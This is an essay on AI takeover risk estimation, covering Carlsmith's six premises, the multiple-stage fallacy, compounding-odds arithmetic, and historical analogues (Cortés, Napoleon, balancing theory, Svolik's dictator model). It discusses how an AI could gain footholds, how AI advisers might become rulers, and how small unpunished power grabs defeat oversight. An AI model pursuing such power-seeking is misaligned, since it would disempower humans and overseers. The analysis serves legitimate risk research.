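# Whether early gains make the later steps of an AI takeover easier

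## Multiplying the steps of a takeover, and what changes when the odds are not fixed

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's main resources and decisions against the will of humans. No such takeover has happened, so researchers can't estimate its probability from past cases. Instead, they usually split it into steps, such as someone building very capable systems, some of those systems seeking power, and humans failing to stop them. They then estimate a probability for each step and multiply. The product shrinks quickly as the number of steps grows. Six steps with a 70% chance each give about 12%, and ten give about 3%.

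Critics of such estimates object that the steps of a takeover are not independent. An AI system that steals money at the first step can spend it on computing power, for instance, which may make the second step easier than it looked in advance. How far this happens is partly an empirical question, and historical conquests, models of AI growth and a real incident are all relevant to it. But much of the dispute is only about arithmetic, which comes first here.

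### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, worked out an estimate of this kind in detail. He wrote it at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, a profile page, he now works at the AI company Anthropic. The report concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring real power (research, strategy, hacking, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over humans would do for those plans. Carlsmith's premises all concern the period up to 2070, and he attached a probability to each:

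1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
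6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in how good humanity's future could be: 95%.

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10%. Adding between six and twelve percentage points to each of the first five premises is enough to double the product, so the increase need not reflect a large change of mind. Carlsmith found that low and high inputs moved the result from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. Other people's figures for AI catastrophe also vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gave 10% to 20% and also said that anyone who offers a number is making a wild guess.

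Every figure after the first in Carlsmith's list is a conditional probability, which assumes that all earlier steps have succeeded. The 65% at the fourth premise is therefore his probability that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage if people can build the systems, want to build them, and find safe ones much harder to make. David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls Carlsmith's list a leading formulation of the argument and restates the premises without the conditions. That is fine for a philosophical discussion, but nobody could multiply probabilities for the premises in that form.

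Thorstad's own objection shows why the conditions matter. The usual arguments for the third and fourth premises both rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue it. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his goals too, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. He thinks the leading arguments do not show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. Someone who accepts this should assign a lower probability to both premises. Likewise, someone who became convinced of the third premise would have reason to assign a higher probability to the fourth, even before any AI system had gained anything.

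The first three premises describe the world in which a takeover could begin. AI systems act in the fourth and fifth, so early gains would make a difference there. A campaign, meaning a takeover attempt made of many steps spread over time (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phases of takeover are one example), falls mostly within the fifth premise, which has a single figure of 40%. Carlsmith did not break that figure down, but he described forces that could push it up or down. Misaligned systems might become, like an escaped virus, "more and more difficult to stop as their power grows". But serious incidents might also lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements or outright bans.

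Early gains can raise Carlsmith's total only so far, because the campaign comes late in his list of premises. If early gains made the fifth premise certain, the product would rise from 5% to about 13%. If they made the fourth certain as well, it would reach about 20%. The remaining doubt is about whether people will build such systems and how hard it is to make them safe, and money or servers that an AI system steals later would not affect either.

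### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the whole method. In a Facebook post that circulated in 2016, he called it the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the stages leading to an event, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages, which Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* names as the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame, and gave Trump at best an even chance of passing each. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while traders on prediction markets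 put it at about 75%.

Yudkowsky advised never estimating probabilities this way, for three reasons. He argues that people judge the later stages by what they believe now, instead of what they would believe after seeing the earlier stages succeed, and that even those who know this rarely adjust enough. They forget that there may be other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid probabilities like 90% or 95% because these sound overconfident, so multiplying enough stages will bring the estimate for any event close to zero.

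The advice goes further than the faults do. The formula behind such estimates is the chain rule of probability:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The rule holds for any events, however strongly they depend on each other, and it gives the right answer for any number of stages if the conditional probabilities are right. Those probabilities may have to be high. If an event with ten stages has an even chance of happening, the stages must average about 93% each. An estimator who is unwilling to assign probabilities that high will get the wrong answer because of those estimates, not because of the rule.

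Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method along these lines. Yudkowsky had singled out Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) as an especially bad case. Kaufman pointed out that his figures were conditional all along. He added that businesses use the same method to predict what share of people will pass through every stage of a sale, and that they get decent results, better than they would by guessing the total. A forecaster from the Good Judgment Project recalled, in a comment quoted beneath a repost of Yudkowsky's piece, that the project's best forecasters multiplied stages all the time.

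This evidence is encouraging, but I would not generalize far from it. Kaufman's own example is a reason for caution, because a business can watch thousands of customers and measure what fraction of those who reach the third stage go on to the fourth.

Nobody has such counts for takeovers, so forecasters have to estimate each conditional probability by imagining a world in which several surprising things have already happened. Kaufman grants that this is hard and that the difficulty is a reason to trust such estimates less.

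The complaint about other routes is also right, within limits. The chain rule gives the probability that every listed step happens, so the product is too low if the outcome can happen another way. Carlsmith accepted this about his own list and suggested adding a percentage point or two. He also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He did not think this check proved much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

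A more recent dispute shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether someone has really conditioned each estimate on the earlier steps. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five stages to get a 2.6% chance of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI, and said explicitly that each figure assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that saying so is not enough, because the blogger had also appealed to an "outside view" on each step, a general sense that controversial claims deserve middling odds. Harms gave an example in which multiplying vague figures inflates the risk instead of shrinking it. If humanity must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and a 99% chance feels reasonable for any one year, the chance that AI kills everyone within the century is 63%. To find out which of the five figures is wrong,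 and by how much, one has to examine each stage, as Harms goes on to do.

### Strong all along, or stronger with each step

*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) mentions two possible sources of Silver's error. The first is that whatever makes a candidate win one stage also tends to make him win the others. The second is that winning one stage helps him win the next, an effect campaign reporters call momentum.

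In the Republican contest, Trump led the polls early, which suggests he was strong before anyone voted, but the rules also rewarded early winners. Sam Wang wrote in *Did data journalism lose* (2016) that by January 2016 the nomination rules had tilted the field towards Trump, and he explained in the discussion below the article that they favoured whoever finished first, even without a majority. He estimated that the same voting patterns would have given Trump about 40% of the delegates under the Democrats' more proportional rules. Since the votes are the same in both cases, the difference comes from how many delegates the rules gave for finishing first. Silver later said, in an article quoted in the MetaFilter post *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), that 10% or 15% would have been a proper early estimate of Trump's chances.

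The same two explanations are possible when an AI system passes the first steps of a campaign. Its success may only be evidence that it was strong all along. Or it may have won a foothold, which is a gain, such as access, money, computing power or an ally, that outlasts the step that won it and can be used in later steps. Compounding occurs when gains from earlier steps make later steps more likely to succeed or make them yield more.

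The first explanation can account for a large rise in the odds after the first step, even without compounding. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system passes any step with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1, and gains from earlier steps don't change these probabilities. Out of 100 such systems, 45 strong ones and 5 weak ones pass the first step, so its probability is 0.5. Because 45 of those 50 are strong, the probability of passing the second step after passing the first is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The probability of passing all six steps is about 27%, which is about 17 times the 1.6% found by multiplying six even chances.

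The figures would be the same if we were unsure whether the AI system's targets had good or bad security, rather than whether the system itself was strong or weak.

### Six steps that start at even odds

For the second explanation, suppose everyone knows how strong the system is and only its gains matter. Odds here are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so odds of 1 mean a 50% chance of success and odds of 4 mean an 80% chance.

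If a takeover requires six steps and the odds of success at each are fixed at 1 (a 50% chance), it succeeds with probability 1/64, or 1.6%. If the odds start at 1 but double after each success, the six probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 4/5, 8/9, 16/17 and 32/33, and their product is about 22%. Adding more steps, however many, would only lower this to about 21%, because the system would be almost certain to pass them. If the odds start at 1 but halve after each success, because every gain alarms more opponents, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/9, 1/17 and 1/33, and the takeover succeeds about once in 150,000 attempts.

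| Odds after each success | Chance of passing six steps | Chance of passing an endless chain |
|---|---|---|
| Halve | about 1 in 150,000 | 0 |
| Stay at 1 | 1.6% | 0 |
| Rise by a tenth | 3% | about 1 in 8,000 |
| Go 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 14% | 0 |
| Rise by half | 12% | 9% |
| Double | 22% | 21% |

The last column follows a general rule. If no single step is certain to fail, an endless chain has a positive chance of success exactly when the failure probabilities of its steps, each conditional on success so far, have a finite sum. The chance of passing every step is at most e raised to the power of minus that sum, so an infinite sum makes it zero. The chance is also at least one minus the sum. If the sum is finite, the failure probabilities of the remaining steps eventually add up to less than one, and from that point on the chain has a positive chance of never breaking. For odds that double at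 each step, the failure probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.26.

A takeover can become very unlikely as steps are added, even if each step is more likely to succeed than the one before. If step k fails with probability 1/(k+1), the first step fails half the time, the second a third of the time, and the third a quarter of the time. The chance of passing n steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n+1), which simplifies to 1/(n+1). Six steps all succeed 14% of the time and 99 steps only 1% of the time, although the 99th step on its own has a 99% chance of success. The odds of success in this chain rise by the same amount with each step, from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4. For the odds to double each time, every success would have to add as much as the system already had.

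A real takeover would have a finite number of steps, but the endless chain tests the common intuition that a plan with enough steps must be hopeless. The intuition is correct if the odds are fixed or improve too slowly, but wrong if they double after each step. Even when the chance of success stays above zero, it can be very small, as the row for odds that rise by a tenth shows. The odds may also start to fall. If they double twice and then halve three times, as they might when opponents respond late, six steps succeed about 3% of the time.

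### Taking the gains away

The strong-or-weak system passes all six steps 27% of the time, and the system whose odds double passes them 22% of the time. An observer who saw only their successes would have trouble telling them apart. Suppose defenders can remove every foothold as soon as the system wins it, by freezing accounts, cancelling stolen passwords and taking back servers. The second system then has even odds at every step, and its chance of passing all six drops from 22% to 1.6%. The first system's chance stays at 27%, because removing gains lowers later odds only if the gains had raised them.

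Defenders against the first system have to address the shared cause of all its successes. They can withdraw the AI system or, if the cause is bad security, fix the security.

Failures do more than successes to distinguish the two explanations, provided the AI system survives to try again. If the strong-or-weak system fails its first attempt, it is probably weak, and its chance on the next attempt falls to 18%. If the system that depends on gains fails, its chance is still one half, as long as the attempt used up nothing. In practice both explanations will usually hold to some degree, and a real campaign will include few attempts to learn from.

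### Increasing returns

How quickly the odds improve depends on how much each gain brings in. Economists call returns increasing when each further unit of a resource brings in more than the one before. W. Brian Arthur, who studied why one technology drives out its rivals, listed four conditions that favour increasing returns: high set-up costs, which a producer spreads over more and more units; learning through use; benefits from using what others use; and self-fulfilling expectations, because people back whatever they think will win. In 2000 the political scientist Paul Pierson applied the list to politics and stressed that those who hold power can also use it to change the rules in their own favour.

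Compounding does not require any of this. Money in a savings account compounds at a constant interest rate, with the hundredth dollar earning as much as the first. Gains can compound even when returns are diminishing. A thief who robs the worst-guarded accounts first will find each later theft harder, but may still use the takings from one to pay for the next.

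## Cortés in Mexico, 1519 to 1521: allies won early make up the later army

Hernán Cortés landed on the coast of Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 Spaniards. In August 1521 he captured Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Aztec Empire, which ruled several million people. By then tens of thousands of indigenous warriors were fighting on his side, nearly all from states that had been strangers or enemies when he landed. Early gains should have made the later steps easier in this conquest, if they ever do.

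Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) brought the case into the debate about AI with *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts. He concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, even if it starts with a tiny fraction of the region's resources, knows little about the place, quarrels within itself, and has only somewhat better technology and diplomatic skill. He wanted to correct a simple model in which a newcomer has to become stronger than everyone else combined, and so needs something like godlike technology. He therefore thinks a takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes suppose. It might not even require new physical technology. One human faction with AI advisers could defeat the others, and the advisers could end up as the real rulers.

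Kokotajlo acknowledged that he is not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail, and he thought that one set of cases could suggest something about AI but not prove it. A few months later, after reading some histories, he had not changed his mind. In his short talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that conquerors persuade people to obey them, partly by beating rivals one at a time, and that "each victory gets you more allies" for the next battle. Cortés's campaign is well enough documented to check whether his gains compounded in this way.

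### From the coast to the siege

Cortés had sailed from Cuba without its governor's permission. The historian Matthew Restall counts 450 men on the expedition, while Grunberg (2022) counts almost 600 in *Cuando Moctezuma conoció a Cortés*, a hostile review of a book by Restall. Before marching inland, Cortés founded a port at Vera Cruz, left some men to hold it, and sent a ship to Spain with news of a rich empire. The Totonacs, who lived near the coast, were among his first allies. He learned from his interpreters that the empire made cities choose between paying tribute and brutal defeat. Camilla Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, writes that he also learned from them that his best strategy was to turn people against these hated overlords.

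Cortés's most valuable ally was Tlaxcala, an independent state and an old enemy of the Mexica, who ruled Tenochtitlan. The Tlaxcalans fought him at first, but made peace after he burned more than ten of their villages, one of which, by his own account, had over 3,000 houses. Many hundreds of their warriors then went with him into Tenochtitlan in November 1519. Kokotajlo's summary places this alliance after the Spaniards' expulsion from the capital in 1520, and describes Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking about rebelling. The correct order helps Kokotajlo's argument, because Cortés already had the alliance when he was expelled.

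What he gained inside the capital is much less clear. Cortés told the king of Spain that he had seized the emperor, Moctezuma, after about a week and had ruled through him for months. Kokotajlo accepts this. Townsend doubts it, because about 500 Spaniards were living among a quarter of a million people and relied on them for every meal, and because Cortés told nobody abroad of his supposed triumph, although he had men who could build ships. She thinks the arrest was in about April 1520. Restall denies that Moctezuma was ever a prisoner, according to Cañizares-Esguerra's review of *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. Grunberg replies that many witnesses in the archives contradict this. If Townsend's date is right, Cortés took Moctezuma hostage in desperation and used him to convince some newly arrived Spaniards that he controlled the country. He would not have spent half a year drawing on the emperor's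 authority.

Those Spaniards had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo estimates that their captain, Pánfilo de Narváez, had a force twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés left part of his army in the capital, surprised Narváez near the coast and took hundreds of the newcomers into his service. This was a large gain, but it also helped cause his worst defeat. The Mexica had seen that the Spaniards were divided, and the garrison in the capital had massacred warriors dancing at a religious festival. The city rose against the Spaniards, who fled along its causeways on the night of 30 June 1520.

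By Townsend's figures, between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 Tlaxcalans died in the flight. Cortés lost the capital, his hostage and much of his army in one night. This was a common-cause loss, a single event that removes many footholds at once, but he kept his footholds outside the city. Tlaxcala took in the survivors, and Spanish ships could still land at Vera Cruz.

Seven ships arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520, because word had spread since Cortés sent out his first reports, and three more followed early in 1521. Cortés built forts along the road to the sea and attacked villages that sided with the Mexica, most of which made peace. On 28 April 1521 he counted 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, and some 700 foot soldiers. The total of about 900 is reasonably close to the 1,000 in Kokotajlo's essay. Grunberg estimates that about 2,100 conquistadors took part in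 all, so most of them had not come with Cortés.

The siege lasted from late May to 13 August. Estimates of the number of allied warriors range from about 50,000 to 200,000, but none is reliable because sixteenth-century writers did not treat numbers as exact. Even at the low end, Spaniards made up less than 2% of the army. The coalition kept growing during the siege, as the lakeside city of Xochimilco and several Otomí villages joined it. In the excerpt *Cortes Decides to Destroy Tenochtitlan* (2004), Cortés recalls telling them to come ready for an assault in two days, to find out whether they were true allies.

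Cortés admits in *Spaniards Assault Tenochtitlan* that some allies at Coyoacan had rebelled and joined the defenders. After a defeat in which the Mexica captured and sacrificed about forty Spaniards, many more of his allies withdrew. The usual explanation for their return is that priests of the Nahua, the Nahuatl-speaking peoples of central Mexico, had predicted a great victory within eight days, and it did not come. In Cortés's letters, the allies return just after another ship brings powder and crossbows, and Townsend suspects that this mattered more. On either account, the allies were judging who would win. Arthur lists such expectations among the conditions for increasing returns, and they can shrink a coalition as quickly as they build it.

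### Whose power was growing

Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, argues that Cortés, who described the war as his own achievement, was neither exceptional nor in control. In Restall's view, he stood out mainly because he survived a war that killed about two-thirds of the Spanish invaders. According to Cañizares-Esguerra's summary of Restall's later book, the Tlaxcalans chose the route to the capital. They also planned the massacre of lords at Cholula on the way, because Cholula had recently left their alliance for the Aztecs. The siege was a war among Nahua factions, in which leading families of the city of Texcoco formed a new alliance with Tlaxcala.

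Other recent historians lean the same way. Jason Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviewed eight of their books. Stefan Rinke, for example, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war. Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies" because local leaders often recruited the Spaniards.

Grunberg thinks this goes too far. He finds no source that describes the war as one between a Tlaxcalan alliance and a Mexica alliance. In his reading, Cortés consulted his captains but made the final decisions, and he quickly recognised how much discontent there was in the empire and used it to build alliances. Cortés also placed himself above the alliance as the representative of a distant king. His partners had their own reasons for following him, including old grudges and plunder.

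Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or been overwhelmed without their allies, but she attributes the allies' loyalty to Spanish technology in a broad sense. On open ground, 200 Spaniards with horses, steel and crossbows could hold off masses of opponents, and a few mounted men could destroy a village whose warriors were away. Spanish ships could keep bringing reinforcements. She concludes that Europeans were bound to defeat the Mexica sooner or later, under Cortés or a later commander. If so, much of Cortés's success reflected an advantage that the Spaniards had from the start. Part of that advantage was that Spain could send another expedition if one failed.

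Kokotajlo argues against putting too much weight on equipment, because he doubts that 500 local warriors with the same weapons and training would have taken over Mexico. That seems right, although such warriors would also have lacked the ships and supply line that Townsend counts as technology.

The coalition's power clearly compounded, whoever was leading it. It is less clear that Cortés's own power did, because he could not keep allies who thought he was losing. Still, his early gains did more than reveal Spanish strength. The men who escaped in July 1520 were as skilled as they had been in June, but they would probably not have lasted long if Tlaxcala had turned them away. Cortés later led expeditions to Honduras and California and, by Restall's account, did badly on both. Restall takes this as a sign of mediocrity, but it is also what one would expect if much of Cortés's power in 1521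 came from conflicts within central Mexico that he could not exploit elsewhere.

### Smallpox

Critics of Kokotajlo's essay objected that disease, not cunning or technology, destroyed the American empires. Smallpox probably came to Mexico with Narváez's expedition, and it struck Tenochtitlan after the Spaniards had fled. It therefore cannot explain the alliance with Tlaxcala, the entry into the capital or the defeat of Narváez. It could have decided the siege, but Kokotajlo thinks it did not, because it hit Cortés's allies too and a huge army still defended the city. Townsend also mentions the argument that disease weakened both sides and so did not settle the outcome. Restall gives epidemics a more central role, one of the few points on which Grunberg says he is right.

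The argument from equal losses is incomplete because many Spaniards had been exposed to smallpox before and were immune. An epidemic that weakened the Mexica and the Tlaxcalans equally would still have strengthened the Spaniards relative to both. That would have made a modest difference during the siege, when the Tlaxcalans and the Spaniards wanted the same thing, and a larger one once their aims diverged.

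### From allies to subjects

The Spaniards later broke their treaties and asserted control over their former partners, which took much longer than the war. A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's talk points out that the Spaniards at first ruled through local elites, took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, and gave Tlaxcala a favoured status. According to Townsend, when Cortés ordered Nahua nobles to send their sons to the friars' school, the families sent servants instead. Indigenous soldiers also joined the companies that left the old capital to conquer other regions, so the coalition of 1521 continued to win territory for Spain.

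Historians have no agreed explanation for how the Spaniards came to dominate allies who outnumbered them. One likely cause is that the allies lost their common enemy when Tenochtitlan fell, and their old rivalries made it hard to unite against the Spaniards. Another is that ships kept bringing the Spaniards men and weapons from overseas, while the allies had no such source. A third is that epidemics continued to reduce the indigenous population. Kokotajlo suggests, without much confidence, that disease may have been what allowed the Spaniards to betray their allies.

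This part of the story is closest to his picture of AI advisers who end up as rulers. Tlaxcala had good reasons to join Cortés in 1519 and to stay with him in 1520, but each decision strengthened a partner it would later be unable to control.

### Other conquests, and expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo's other two cases fit this pattern less well. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic, and captured the emperor Atahualpa at their first meeting. He used the hostage to stay alive and give orders, then allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco. But Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and destroyed four columns of reinforcements, and Spanish control was not complete until 1572. The historian Alan Covey, whose book Dyck reviews, gives examples of Incas capturing horses and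 forcing Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. Afonso de Albuquerque, who fought for Portugal in the Indian Ocean from 1506, usually had about a thousand men and also relied on local allies, with no epidemic or civil war to help him. His enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did. However, he wanted to hold strategic ports rather than rule empires, and he did not win all the ports he wanted; his attack on Aden in 1513 failed.

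Kokotajlo denies that he chose convenient cases. He argues that three such conquests from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He also says he predicted a third case before he found Afonso. That is some evidence of a pattern, but searching for successful conquerors leaves out those who failed. When someone asked him about failures after his talk, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

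Narváez led one of them. He landed in Florida in 1528 with several hundred men, marched inland and lost contact with his ships. He found no rich empire with resentful subjects, so he had no ally like Tlaxcala to feed and shelter him after a setback. Only four of the men who went inland reached Mexico, eight years later.

A Spanish settlement in Virginia began more promisingly in 1570, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, with a peaceful start and an interpreter, Paquiquineo, who had been baptised and had spent four years in Cuba. Once the ships had left, he led a rebellion that killed all but one of the Europeans, and Philip II cancelled further exploration of that coast. Kokotajlo attributes much of the conquistadors' success to their experience with unfamiliar peoples, which their opponents lacked, but in Virginia it was the local leader who had that experience.

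Something similar happened in Chile, where Spaniards had already founded towns and received regular support from Peru. In 1553 the Mapuche killed the governor, Pedro de Valdivia. Their commander, Lautaro, had once been Valdivia's servant and knew how the Spaniards fought. The Mapuche later adopted horses, and after 1598 they drove the Spaniards out of their towns south of the Biobío River. The Mapuche had no emperor whose capture could make the rest obey, and no capital whose fall would end the war.

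## Napoleon, 1805 to 1815: gains that brought opponents together

Between 1805 and 1809 Napoleon defeated Austria, Prussia and Russia, the other great powers on the European mainland, and all three then became his allies. When he invaded Russia in 1812, about half of his soldiers came from outside France, including some from Austria and Prussia. By the end of 1813 nearly all of these allies were fighting him. Cortés had also lost allies when he seemed to be losing, but many of them returned.

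### How each war supplied the next

In December 1805 Napoleon beat an Austrian and Russian army at Austerlitz. Austria had to give up Venetia and the Tyrol and pay 40 million francs. The Tyrol went to Bavaria, which had fought on Napoleon's side and now had a stake in keeping Austria weak. The following July, Bavaria and fifteen other German states formed the Confederation of the Rhine under his protection and promised 63,000 soldiers for any common war.

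Three months later he destroyed most of the Prussian army within weeks. In the peace of 1807, Prussia gave up territory holding about half its population, and a further agreement in 1808 limited its army to 42,000 men and required it to pay 140 million francs. Napoleon turned Prussia's Polish lands into the Duchy of Warsaw, which raised another army for him. Austria fought him again in 1809, lost, and gave up more than three million subjects and another 85 million francs.

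These victories alone don't prove compounding. Napoleon won at Austerlitz before he had most of these resources, so he was clearly strong from the start. The size of his later armies is better evidence. In 1805 he marched against Austria with about 200,000 men, nearly all from France. In 1812, counting reinforcements, he sent about three times as many into Russia. Estimates of the total differ, but a common breakdown is:

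| Origin | Soldiers |
|---|---|
| France, including annexed territory | 302,000 |
| German states, Austria, Prussia and Switzerland | 190,000 |
| Poland and Lithuania | 90,000 |
| Italy, Illyria, Spain and Portugal | 32,000 |
| Total | 614,000 |

Austria sent about 30,000 of these men and Prussia about 20,000. Napoleon's allies and subjects outside France had doubled his army, but his chances of winning did not rise in proportion, because so many men and horses soon used up the food along the Russian roads. He lost well over 100,000 soldiers to hunger, disease and desertion before the first great battle.

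### From allies to opponents within a year

Most of Napoleon's main army was dead, captured or missing by the end of December 1812. The Austrian and Prussian corps, which had guarded the flanks, survived largely intact, so the campaign weakened Napoleon far more than it weakened the two allies with most reason to resent him. On 30 December the Prussian commander, Yorck, signed a truce with the Russians without his king's permission. Prussia allied with Russia in February 1813 and declared war on France in March.

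Napoleon raised a new army and won two battles in May 1813, but these victories no longer brought him allies. Austria offered to mediate, and joined his enemies in August when the talks failed. Bavaria changed sides on 8 October, after Austria had promised to respect its independence. Later that month, Saxon troops went over to the enemy during the battle of Leipzig, which Napoleon lost. Most of the remaining German states changed sides within weeks. The allies entered Paris in March 1814, and he abdicated in April.

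When an ally changes sides, a ruler loses its troops and his opponents gain them. Suppose a ruler has 400,000 soldiers of his own and 200,000 from allies, and faces 400,000 opponents. He outnumbers them three to two. If his allies change sides, his opponents outnumber him three to two, even without any casualties. Napoleon was vulnerable to this kind of reversal because he had left Austria and Prussia with their own governments, treasuries and generals. They could fight him as soon as they decided he would lose, without first organising a revolt. Each defection also made the next one safer. Bavaria took a much smaller risk by changing sides in October, when Austria was already in the war, than it would have taken in January.

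Not every ally thought this way. Most Polish troops stayed with Napoleon, because their state had little future without him.

Napoleon escaped from exile, landed in France in March 1815 and regained the country within three weeks, as the soldiers sent to stop him joined him instead. But the other powers declared him an outlaw twelve days after he landed, renewed their alliance before the end of the month and defeated him at Waterloo in June. They had been much slower to combine between 1805 and 1809, when Prussia stayed out of the wars of 1805 and 1809 and Austria stayed out of the war of 1806.

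### How often balancing fails

Political scientists call it balancing when other parties join forces against whoever is growing strongest. In internal balancing, a state builds up its own strength for the same purpose, as Prussia did when it reformed its army after 1807. Bandwagoning is the opposite of balancing and means joining the stronger side. In *The Balance of Power in World History*, Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) count a state as bandwagoning if it allies with a state that could come to dominate the whole system in order to beat a local rival, even if the rival is the more immediate threat. By this strict standard, Bavaria bandwagoned for eight years and then balanced.

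Many scholars of international relations used to think that balancing would reliably prevent any one state from dominating the rest. Most of their evidence came from modern Europe, where coalitions had stopped Napoleon and others. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) presented eight case studies of older or non-European systems, including the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek cities facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China before its unification in 221 BC, the Americas and East Asia. They asked whether one state came to dominate and whether the others had tried to stop it, because balancing might be common and still fail.

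One state came to dominate in case after case. Wohlforth and colleagues concluded that balancing is not a universal law. They argued that their choice of cases could not affect this conclusion, since a single clear counterexample refutes a universal claim. That is correct, but eight chosen cases can't show how often balancing fails. The companion book covers more than forty state systems across 7,500 years. According to Oxford University Press (2019), balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common, and Europe was exceptional in never having a single dominant power.

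The survey counts outcomes, so this result is not a 50% failure rate for balancing. Power can stay evenly spread because no state is strong enough to attack, even if no coalition has formed. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, similarly distinguishes theories of why states balance from theories of why power ends up balanced. After reviewing four books, he also rejects the view that a balance is the normal condition of international politics.

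Kaufman and colleagues discuss several reasons for failure, of which free riding is the simplest. Every threatened state benefits if someone stops the rising power, but those that fight suffer the losses, so each prefers to leave the fighting to others. The rising power can encourage this by buying off possible opponents one at a time. After Austerlitz, Napoleon offered Prussia Hanover, and Prussia took it. Ten months later, Prussia fought him with only Russia and Saxony as significant allies on land.

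States may also recognise the threat too late. Several of them may be trying to expand at once, and a coalition against the strongest may help a worse one take its place. A nearby enemy may seem more urgent than a more powerful but distant one.

It also matters whether a conqueror can absorb territory, meaning tax and recruit there as effectively as at home. If he can, each victory leaves fewer possible opponents and makes him permanently stronger. Wohlforth and colleagues found that domination is likely when the leading state can do this and no new powers enter the system from outside. The state of Qin absorbed its rivals and unified China. Napoleon governed some of his conquests directly, but much of his extra manpower came from rulers who could withdraw it. Britain and Russia also lay at the edges of the continent, where he could not easily reach them.

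### Small steps that go unpunished

Allies can lose the ability to change sides without losing a war. In his 2009 article *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, the political scientist Milan Svolik modelled how this happens inside dictatorships. A dictator usually shares power with a coalition of generals, ministers or party leaders. In Svolik's account, the dictator can use his position to take more power at their expense, and they can try to deter him by threatening a coup. Svolik found that insiders had removed about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means since the Second World War.

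The coalition in the model can't see clearly what the dictator is doing. A new appointment to the secret police, for example, might be routine or part of a power grab. A coup is also dangerous for those who attempt it. A cautious dictator can therefore take a little power at a time, and each step that goes unpunished makes a later coup less likely to succeed.

An example with invented numbers, simpler than Svolik's equations, shows how small steps can make a coup not worth attempting. In this example, the allies gain 1 unit by removing a ruler who is grabbing power, gain nothing by removing one who isn't, and lose 3 units if the coup fails. If the ruler has a 10% chance of surviving, a coup is worth attempting once the allies are more than one-third sure that he is grabbing power. If small steps raise his chance of survival to 15%, they need to be 53% sure, and at 20% they need to be 75%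 sure. At 25%, a coup is not worth attempting even if they are certain. In general, if the allies gain B by removing a ruler who is grabbing power and lose C if the coup fails, their threat stops being credible when his chance of survival reaches B/(B + C).

Svolik calls a ruler below such a threshold a contested dictator and one above it an established dictator, who no longer needs to hide what he is doing. Stalin rose from contested to established. He worked with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then turned on Bukharin. At each stage his partners could have joined his victims, but by the mid-1930s nobody left in the leadership could realistically have removed him. Napoleon never reached that point with Austria, which still had an army large enough to hurt him.

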